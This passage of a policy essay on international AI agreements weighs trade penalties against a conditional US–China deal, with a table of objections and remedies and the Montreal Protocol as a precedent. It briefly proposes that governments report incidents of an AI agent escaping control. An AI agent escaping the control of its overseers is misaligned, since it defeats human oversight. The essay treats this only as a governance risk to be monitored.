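| Objection to outside authority | End dates, a right to leave, deals without a new institution | Other members can rely on the agreement less |
| Domestic politics | Going ahead and keeping the text open for a later government | The next government can leave again |
| Disbelief in the risk | Incident reports, shared tests, a pause that depends on what they find | Convincing evidence may arrive only after serious harm |

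Trade penalties are the strongest remedy in climate economics, but they address the explanation for American non-participation that has the weakest evidence. They could also make the other causes worse. An administration that already suspects foreign governments of trying to control American companies would see a penalty such as a ban on uncertified models as proof, and voters might agree.

A conditional deal with China has better prospects, because it fits both the US fear of losing the race and the US preference for agreements that don't create a new international body. The September deal is of this type, although it requires almost nothing of either side. A useful next step would be a duty that is easy to meet and to check, such as reporting an agent's escape within a fixed number of days. If both governments met it, each would have some evidence of how the other behaves before either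 risked its position by agreeing to limit training.

The remedies can also support one another. Countries outside the core can prepare the definitions and tests that the two leaders would need, and incident reports can persuade officials who now think the danger is exaggerated. The Montreal Protocol developed in a similar order. In 1985, governments signed a convention that required research but no cuts. Two years later, when the evidence was stronger and the American government was convinced that acting served its own interest, they agreed on binding limits.
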